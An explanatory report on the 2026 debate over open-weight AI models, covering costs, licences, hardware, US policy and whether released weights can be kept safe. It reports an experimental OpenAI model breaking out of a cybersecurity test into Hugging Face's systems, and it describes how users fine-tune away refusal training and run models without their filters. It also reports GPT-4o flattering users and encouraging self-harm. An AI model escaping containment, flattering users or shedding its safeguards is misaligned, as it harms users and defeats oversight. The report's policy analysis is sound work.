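# Open-weight AI models: the debate over keeping them available after the safety incidents of 2026

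## What are open-weight models, and why is access to them in dispute?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a current language model has billions of them. A computer produces each answer by doing arithmetic on the weights and the user's text. Anyone who has the weights and a computer large enough to load them can run the model without the developer's help. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Google's Gemma and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are open-weight.

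Access to open-weight models is in dispute mainly because a developer cannot take the weights back once they are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control. The same was true of the much weaker models of 2023. By December 2026, however, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by about three months on one index, Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models, and officials in Washington had spent part of the summer considering whether to restrict those models.

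### One request, followed twice

Suppose a programmer pastes code into a model and asks it to find a security flaw. An attacker and a defender might word this request identically, so it is a good example of what each arrangement allows.

With a hosted model, the request travels over the internet to the provider's servers, under an account that the provider can limit or close. The provider can screen the request before the main model receives it, for instance with a smaller model that looks for signs of misuse. The main model may then decline the request if its refusal training (training a model to decline harmful requests) covers the case. The provider can also screen the answer before sending it, and can keep logs and search them for patterns that no single request would reveal. All of these are safeguards, a word that covers both what a developer trains into a model and what a host runs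 around it. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, notes that the companies behind closed models can modify their safeguards as new risks emerge. This supervision reduces the programmer's privacy, since the provider can read the code, and sometimes makes the model less useful, since a filter may block defenders as well as attackers.

To use a downloaded copy, the programmer gets the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and loads them with serving software. The site can record the download, but neither the site nor the developer can monitor what happens afterwards. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a setup guide for a large Chinese model, includes a sample request addressed to "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, with the word "EMPTY" where a hosted service would require an access key. The request never leaves the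 machine, and there is no filter or log unless the operator sets one up. The weights include the effects of refusal training, but the operator can remove those with further training. Nobody outside can stop the request, and the old copy keeps working even if the developer later publishes a safer version.

Control has moved from the provider to whoever runs the machine. A hospital or bank can have its security staff log and filter what employees ask, much as a provider would. But if an attacker runs the model alone, no one else can block the requests.

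Many users of open-weight models rent access from a company that hosts the weights. The host can see, filter and log their requests, but a user who dislikes its rules can switch to another host with the same weights. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic, and nobody can count what people run privately.

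Hanna Foerster, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the software around the model. That software can turn a chatbot into an agent, which is a model that takes many steps by itself using tools such as a browser or a command line. Whoever runs a downloaded copy also chooses its tools and permissions.

### What a release contains, and what users may do with it

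People often loosely call these models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can study or repeat the training. Nathan Lambert helped build one such family, OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since much but not all of their training data is public. Releases that meet the stricter standard are rare. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which sets the usual standard for software, and none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Outside safety researchers can use the weights alone to test what a model does and look at its internal workings, but without the data it is much harder for them to find out why the model came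 to behave as it does.

A licence sets the legal terms of use. Lambert divides the common ones into permissive and custom licences. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the notice. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has an MIT licence, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 have Apache licences. Custom licences add conditions. Companies that sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue, and Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion. Meta's Llama licence bars certain uses. The terms of the first three Gemma generations allowed Google to restrict use remotely, but Google dropped that right with Gemma 4. Courts have tested few of these conditions. They probably influence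 large companies, which can be sued, but are unlikely to deter someone who wants to use a model for a crime.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and a hobbyist might give one a different tone. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Zhipu's page for the series, lists ready-made fine-tuning tools, including the one Zhipu's own team uses. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal training. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they run it on their own servers, where they can inspect and reject training examples.

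Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so it is one way abilities can pass from closed models to open ones without anyone stealing weights. Commercial interests divide opinion on distillation. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the companies behind an industry letter of July 2026 called it a widely used technique and asked policymakers to distinguish it from unlawful copying of closed models. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic, whose business is selling access to closed models, reported in October that industrial-scale distillation attempts had targeted Claude, and it added technical countermeasures.

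### What it takes to run one

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mostly on memory. The memory a model's weights need is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At the usual full precision of 16 bits, a parameter takes two bytes. Quantization, which rounds the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, cuts that to one byte or half a byte but usually makes the model somewhat less capable. The table shows the memory needed for Google's Gemma 4 31B, a small model by current standards, and for GLM-5.2.

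| Model | Precision | Parameters × bytes | Weights alone | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 bits | 31 billion × 2 | 62 GB | one data-centre chip |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 bits | 31 billion × 1 | 31 GB | one data-centre chip |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 bits | 31 billion × 0.5 | 15.5 GB | a consumer graphics card |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 bits | 744 billion × 2 | 1,488 GB | several servers |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 bits | 744 billion × 1 | 744 GB | one server with eight chips |
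| GLM-5.2 | 4 bits | 744 billion × 0.5 | 372 GB | one server with eight chips |

Real requirements are somewhat higher. For the smaller model, Google lists 69.9, 34.9 and 17.5 GB. These figures include an extra 20% for other things that have to load, and are apparently in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones. The text the model is working on also takes memory. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives figures for a slightly older and smaller model with 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits, its weights fill 16.2 GB. A text of about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, adds 1.4 GB, and one of about 32,000 adds 11.2 GB, so hardware that can handle a short conversation may not have enough memory for a long document.

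GLM-5.2 needs a much more powerful machine. The standard setup in vLLM's guide runs the 8-bit version on eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB each. Their combined 1,128 GB leaves roughly 380 GB for the text being processed and other overhead. To use the model's full reading length of a million tokens, the guide recommends eight newer chips with 180 GB each. Those total 1,440 GB, which is still less than the 1,488 GB that the 16-bit weights need, so that version has to be spread over more than one server. Nvidia's 4-bit file is about 465 GB, compared with 372 GB in the table, partly because Nvidia left some portions of the model at higher precision.

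GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This design, known as a mixture of experts, reduces computation and makes the model faster. All the parameters must still be kept in memory, because the model may use different ones for the next token.

A well-equipped home computer can run a model of 30 billion parameters, but GLM-5.2 needs a server that a company, a university or a government would buy, or that someone rents. Smaller models are less capable. On a widely used index of model ability, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top score, and the best one for a single chip 23 points below. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model, although methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need less. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, infrastructure cost was the most frequently named difficulty, at 27%.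 Costs on this scale deter casual users but would do little to deter a state or a well-funded criminal group.

### Who publishes weights

As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. The main developers in the United States include Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Llama and Muse), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Ai2 (OLMo). The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France. Alibaba and other Chinese developers also keep some models closed, as do Google, OpenAI and Meta, so a company's position on open release can vary by product.

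Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's capability gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi trailed by 93 days, because an earlier Claude model had reached its score that long before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. The gap depends on the date of measurement. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The figures also exclude closed models that have not been released.

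### From monitoring to review

US policy used to lean towards leaving open weights unrestricted. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study them, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gathered 332 public comments before it reported in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) focuses on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The agency concluded that the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, including on the lag between closed and open models, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the thresholds were crossed, possibly by limiting access. It acknowledged that, under this approach,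 evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a developer had built or released a model that posed it.

The Trump administration was more supportive of open models. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, it argued that startups need models that do not tie them to one vendor, that businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to a vendor, and that academic research often depends on access to weights. It also saw "geostrategic value" in having the world build on American open models. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was profiting from what Americans shared. The plan partly addressed that worry by directing the government's standards institute to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party positions, according to CSET's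 *Trump’s Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre.

Much has changed since both documents were written. In 2024 NTIA named seven companies and institutes as examples of those that had released weights, and none were Chinese. No model at the time could find software flaws as well as the leading ones do now. In 2026 Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Concern over Mythos prompted an executive order in June that invites companies to let officials examine their strongest models in the 30 days before a public launch. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, a news report from August, described the order as an "about-face" for an administration that had taken a hands-off approach to AI.

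Open-weight models have so far stayed largely outside that review. People familiar with the testing framework told American media that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go to the government for voluntary testing, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). American open-weight models are exempt, though the government may look at them later if their abilities improve sharply. The White House does not intend to publish the framework, so the details rest on these accounts. If they are right, the review leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, a developer cannot withdraw after release. One defence of the exemption is that open-weight models trail closed ones, but that defence weakens as the gap shrinks.

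*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, said that in July U.S. officials were considering procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the department had not listed any open-weight developer in response to the allegations of large-scale distillation. Participants in the Washington debate often conflate objections to a model's country of origin with objections to the publication of its weights. Limits on Chinese models would not reduce the risks of an American open release, while a general U.S. limit on publishing weights would restrict Amazon and Meta but leave Moonshot free to publish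 in China.

### The events of 2026 in order

- 2 June: President Trump signs the order on voluntary government review of powerful models before release.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a directive that it revoked on 30 June according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive*.
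- June: Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.2.
- July: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- Summer: an experimental OpenAI model breaks out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face.
- 20 July: Axios reports that officials are weighing measures against Chinese models.
- 24 July: Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies publish their letter in support of open weights.
- 4 August: the White House shows AI companies its testing framework.
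- August: Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.3.
- 20 August: Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reports that the White House has left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies.
- 4 November: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 1 December: Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo.
- 2 December: the Business Software Alliance, a trade association of business software companies, urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports.

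## What do advocates say open weights give users?

Two documents contain most of the advocates' case. The first is the industry letter of 24 July 2026, led by Microsoft and Nvidia and available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), made a similar case on 5 August in a post titled *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*. Dille reports that the BSA argued in a paper of 2 December that benefits such as lower AI costs reach companies across industry sectors. In 2024, well before Chinese models took the lead, the BSA had already told the US government that open models could increase competition and make AI more transparent and resilient.

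The letter begins with open-source software, which programmers have shared since the 1980s and which now supports most of the internet. The signatories expect open weights to spread AI in the same way. The comparison is only partly apt, because most software costs little to run, while a large model needs a server with eight data-centre chips. Programmers can also read source code to see why a program behaves as it does, but nobody can yet reliably explain a model's behaviour by examining its billions of weights.

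Both documents claim that open weights strengthen cyber defence, and the letter's signatories add that closed models are not inherently safe. The other arguments are about what ordinary users gain. Neither document cites a study or gives a measurement, so evidence for these gains has to come from other sources.

### Wider access

The signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. The BSA adds small businesses and nonprofits to that list. US officials reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in 2024. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* found that wider access to model weights might decentralize the market for AI applications, but that training a leading model would still take vast resources.

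Individuals benefit less directly. Running a model takes suitable hardware and technical knowledge, and most consumers don't need the weights, as McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) points out. They may still gain from cheaper products, better privacy options or applications in their own language.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that more people can find a use for an open model because anyone can build and sell a harness for it. A harness is the software that connects a model to the tools and data it needs for a task. Developers build harnesses for closed models too, but the provider can later change the model, the price or the terms.

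### Lower cost

Of the benefits advocates claim, lower cost has the best data behind it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily prices and token counts from the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them to test scores. Open models cost 84% less than closed ones on average, weighted by use. MIT Sloan's account of the paper gives 87%, which is Nagle and Yue's figure for the summer, when closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue.

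The difference in ability was much smaller than the difference in price. Open models averaged 89.6% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The figure was 93% on a broad knowledge test, 97% in blind comparisons by users and 83% on a programming test. Open models were also catching up faster, taking an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA in early 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

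Some open models were better and cheaper by these measures. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA at $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was used far more, scored 67% at $2.00. Nagle and Yue calculated that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70% if users left a closed model whenever a cheaper open one scored higher. The same reduction across the world market, which they put at $35.1 billion, would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025.

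This estimate is rough, because OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market and its users are probably more willing than most to try an unfamiliar model. The data also exclude chatbot subscriptions and models people run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue note that buyers could get part of the saving by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, although the paper came out eight months before the letter.

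They also ran the calculation in reverse, which is more relevant to a debate about restrictions. If open models had vanished in 2025 and their users had moved to the cheapest closed models of equal ability, spending would have risen by between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This probably understates the loss, since it leaves out fine-tuning and any pressure that open models put on closed prices. But it is a small fraction of $24.8 billion, because most buyers were not using open models.

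Many more people now use open-weight models. Tunguz (2026), an investor, put their share of tokens on the platform OpenRouter at 69.1% in early June 2026 in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, and said use jumps with each group of new releases. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open models alone had passed half of OpenRouter's usage since March, while the platform's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Giveaways account for some of the volume. Dataconomy reported that companies including the maker of Cline, a programming tool, ran promotions for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

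Spending must have shifted less than token use. If open models still cost about 16% as much as closed ones, as they did in Nagle and Yue's data, a 69% share of tokens would account for only about 26% of spending. The same calculation for 2025 gives 3.9%, close to the 4.2% that Nagle and Yue observed.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

Closed models thus probably still earn most of the revenue, even on a marketplace where switching is easy. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores. They list possible reasons for the gap but could not measure how much each one matters.

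Buyers may have sensible reasons for choosing a closed model. Test scores may miss qualities that a business cares about, such as reliability. Companies adapt their prompts and procedures to one model, and redoing that work costs money. A large provider also gives the buyer someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Other buyers may choose a famous name to avoid blame, or have poor information. They may not know that a better model has come out, and Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors.

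Some evidence suggests that tests miss important differences between open and closed models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argued in March 2026 that many of the most impressive gains in leading closed models "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". Interconnects later signed the July letter, so this was a concession from the advocates' side. Programming also grew from 11% to over half of OpenRouter's token use during 2025, according to Dataconomy. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models scored worst relative to closed ones on programming. If differences like these explain most of the preference for closed models, users got something they wanted for much of the $24.8 billion.

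The signatories recommend that buyers keep the most capable systems for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones elsewhere, rather than give up closed models. McGraw Hill says a small open model may do some work faster and at lower cost, such as sorting documents and analyzing internal records.

### When owning the hardware pays

A company can rent an open model from a host and pay by the token, or it can run the model on its own hardware. Hardware costs much the same whether or not anyone uses it, so owning it saves money only above a certain volume:

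*break-even tokens per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (hosted price per token − own running cost per token)*

Suppose an eight-chip server, the kind GLM-5.2 needs, costs a company $15,000 a month, including maintenance and the purchase price spread over several years, and electricity adds $0.03 per million tokens. Both figures are round assumptions. The first two hosted prices in the table are Nagle and Yue's averages for summer 2025, and the third is a price that closed models often exceeded at the time.

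| Hosted service | Price per million tokens | Calculation | Break-even per month | Constant rate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average open model | $0.23 | $15,000 ÷ $0.20 | 75 billion tokens | 29,000 tokens a second |
| Average closed model | $1.86 | $15,000 ÷ $1.83 | 8.2 billion tokens | 3,200 tokens a second |
| Expensive closed model | $10.00 | $15,000 ÷ $9.97 | 1.5 billion tokens | 580 tokens a second |

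A company with 1,000 employees would reach 8.2 billion tokens a month if each employee used 8.2 million. That is plausible for programmers who work with agents all day, but not for office staff who ask a few questions. The comparison with closed models also assumes the open model does the job equally well.

Running an open model on one's own servers rarely costs less than renting the same kind of model from a host. To break even, the company would have to process 29,000 tokens every second, day and night. One server might not be able to handle that, and a second would double both the fixed cost and the break-even volume. A host can keep its chips busy by combining the traffic of many customers, but few companies have enough traffic to do this alone. Falling hosted prices also raise the break-even volume, which would be 150 billion tokens at a price of $0.13. Late-2026 prices vary widely between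 models, so a buyer needs to use its own quotes in the formula, but most will find renting cheaper.

### Competition

Open models are cheap to rent largely because hosts compete. Any company with enough computing power can offer one. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and Microsoft offering GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic sets it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Developers also compete. Tunguz describes the lead in usage passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi. Alibaba, Tencent and others launched models later.

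How long companies will keep releasing open models depends on why they give away something so expensive to train. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect some later return. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that prices also stay low because distillation lets open developers build on work that closed ones paid for, and because of support from the Chinese state. Artzi admits that the point about state support is partly speculation. In either case, a developer could stop publishing if its strategy or funding changed. Users would keep the models they had, but those would gradually fall behind.

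The evidence for competition fits less well with the "American AI leadership" in the letter's title. In October, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* described Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights, and even Amazon's Ergo, released since then, trails Moonshot's best model. Much of the choice American buyers now have comes from Chinese companies. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models and argues that the United States should respond by innovating faster. It compares a ban to the tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left American buyers with higher prices and less choice.

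### Control of data and freedom from a single supplier

The signatories say that open weights let organisations control their own data. This is true when an organisation runs the model on its own machines, but not when it rents from a host. Renting is usually cheaper, as the break-even example shows, so few users will get both the lowest cost and the most privacy.

For privacy, where a model runs matters more than where its developer is based. Some organisations Nagle and Yue spoke to worried that foreign agents might intercept their queries to a foreign model even if they ran it locally. Nagle and Yue call this a misconception. A Chinese company receives the queries sent to its own hosted service, but not those sent to a local copy of its model.

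Running a model also means taking responsibility for it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advises them to consider their legal obligations, risk tolerance and capacity for governance as well as their technical needs. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. A company that adopts such a model may therefore have to find information for itself that a closed provider would have had to give it.

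The June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off customers abroad, strengthened the argument against depending on one supplier, because downloaded copies would have kept working. A company that fine-tunes an open model can also keep the result, whereas a fine-tuned closed model stays on the provider's servers.

Users of open weights still depend somewhat on a particular model and its developer. Prompts and procedures written for one open model may not suit another, just as with closed models. McGraw Hill notes that harnesses are making it easier to switch, but they do so for closed models as well. Although users can modify old weights, they usually have to wait for the developer to produce a substantially better model.

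### Research and skills

The BSA says that open models help researchers evaluate AI systems and study their inner workings. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said he was "very worried" about losing access to Chinese models, since researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. This is among the advocates' stronger claims, even though few releases include the training data. Outsiders who can only query a hosted model cannot examine its weights or test the effects of changing them.

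The claim about skills is harder to assess. The BSA argues that open models give students and workers more tools for learning to build with AI, but it offers no evidence that they learn more this way than with a cheap hosted service. Most courses could probably use small models, so restricting only the most capable releases would do little harm to teaching. It would do more harm to safety researchers, who need to study strong models because weak ones may behave differently.

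### Who signed the letter, and when

The list of signatories grew quickly. The first version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Xinhua, in a report datelined the same day, counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a total of 235 on 2 August, including Amazon. Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later, but Anthropic did not sign.

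OpenAI's signature was unexpected because Axios had reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that China's progress was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models. The company did not explain how the framework would work. It had also warned about distillation. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*), but he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models.

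Within days OpenAI had signed a letter that defends distillation as a common technique and opposes sweeping restrictions on it. These positions differ sharply in emphasis but can be reconciled, since the letter also accepts legal action against unlawful copying and does not rule out evaluating models. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* accuses OpenAI of endorsing the letter in public while pursuing the opposite aim in private. Foundation Capital is a venture capital firm, and many startups that such firms fund would benefit from cheap models. Its accusation concerns private lobbying, which outsiders cannot easily check.

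### Who stands to gain

Nearly every company in this debate has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run models, whoever makes them. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* makes the same point about IBM and Dell, which sell computing equipment or services. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, want to rely less on its chips, which gives Nvidia another reason to want customers who run open models. Companies that build products on other companies' models want those models to be cheap. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells AI programming tools, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the field would welcome it. The BSA's members build their software with both open and closed models.

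OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Axios noted that plentiful open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce their profit margins. OpenAI also had a reason to sign. It worked "very closely with the government", in Brockman's words, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Forlini suggests that it may fear officials deciding which models companies can offer. Google has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and publishes the open-weight Gemma series.

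David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules in ways that keep out competitors. On this view, safety requirements that a large laboratory can easily afford might stop a smaller one from releasing a model. OpenAI replied that a national framework would let the government assess models quickly and get powerful tools to people who defend computer systems.

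Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter three days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He asked instead for limits on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed. Anthropic had also supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

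Amodei's reply answers the charge that Anthropic wants a ban, but it does not resolve the concern about regulatory capture. Two of the three measures would mainly hurt Chinese competitors, and advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict models that companies had developed independently. Testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a large company can afford it more easily. These points do not refute Amodei's warning that releases are irrevocable, and the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

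Foundation Capital argues that the signatories, except OpenAI, deserve more trust because they and their customers both want lower prices and more choice. The signatories' interests do largely match those of people who buy and use AI. But someone whose bank is attacked with the help of an open model may be neither a customer nor a supplier, and the signatories have less commercial reason to consider that person's losses.

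## Can released weights be made safe?

Critics of open release worry mostly about misuse. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its ways of stopping harmful use and cannot get them back. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the signatories of the July letter concede it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), credits open weights with real benefits but warns that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Three of its contributors work for Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models, so this view is not confined to companies that sell closed models.

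According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Users of an open-weight model could remove most safeguards of this kind. Tse and colleagues say the report also finds that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

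In the reply to the July letter that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei says his first concern is that an authoritarian government could build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army. His second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, but wants tests before release to settle the question.

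Tse and colleagues focus on misuse and accidents. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### Which protections survive publication

The provider of a closed model can put six layers of protection between a harmful request and a harmful result. The table shows what happens to each when a developer publishes the weights.

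| Layer | With a closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves dangerous material out of training | Still works, but users can supply the missing material |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Comes with the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Smaller models screen requests and answers | Work only if the operator installs them and leaves them on |
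| Usage monitoring | The provider searches its logs for signs of misuse | Ends on private machines, though hosts can monitor their own customers |
| Account bans | The provider shuts out abusers | The developer has no accounts to close |
| Withdrawal | The developer repairs the model or takes it offline | Existing copies keep working |

The developer therefore keeps no control over the last four, and users can undo the second. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by AISI staff, counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) found hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. Removing refusals from the largest models takes skill and expensive hardware, but once one person has done it, others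 can download the altered copy.

Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets had this effect, so a law firm that trains a model on its contracts may make it less cautious without knowing it. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, a large model's good behavior at release may be a poor guide to how altered copies will behave.

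Closed models partly share this problem. Researchers have weakened their refusals through providers' own fine-tuning services, although the providers' classifiers still screen exchanges with the altered model. Kimi K3, by contrast, had little protection to remove. TechInformed reports that government testers found its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Developers can publish a classifier along with the weights, as Alibaba has done with Qwen3Guard, but an attacker would run the model without it. Tse and colleagues still recommend the practice because it prevents some accidental misuse, deters people with little skill and gives honest companies a starting point for their own protections.

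### Why the loss is permanent

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could ask Hugging Face to remove the file, which would make the model harder to find but would not affect copies already on other machines.

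A repaired version of an open model helps only those who install it. This affects honest users too, because many products may be built on the same few open models and share their flaws. A closed provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once, while an open developer depends on each downstream company to update.

Permanence also lets small risks accumulate. Each release may add little danger beyond what earlier models already allow, but Tse and colleagues, drawing on Bengio and colleagues, warn that a series of such releases can amount to a large increase, even if each looked acceptable at the time. The marginal-risk test that NTIA favoured in 2024 can miss this because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

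Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers can no longer withdraw those models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Of the six layers, filtered training data is the most likely to survive tampering by users, because someone who removes a model's refusals still cannot extract information the model never learned.

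Much of the current interest in filtering training data goes back to *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. They removed material related to biological risks from the training data and trained models on the rest. Casper and colleagues report that the filter worked in several stages and needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It also removed many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, models from this and similar studies resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The Casper review and *Deep Ignorance* share five authors, so some of the praise for filtering comes from people who helped develop it.

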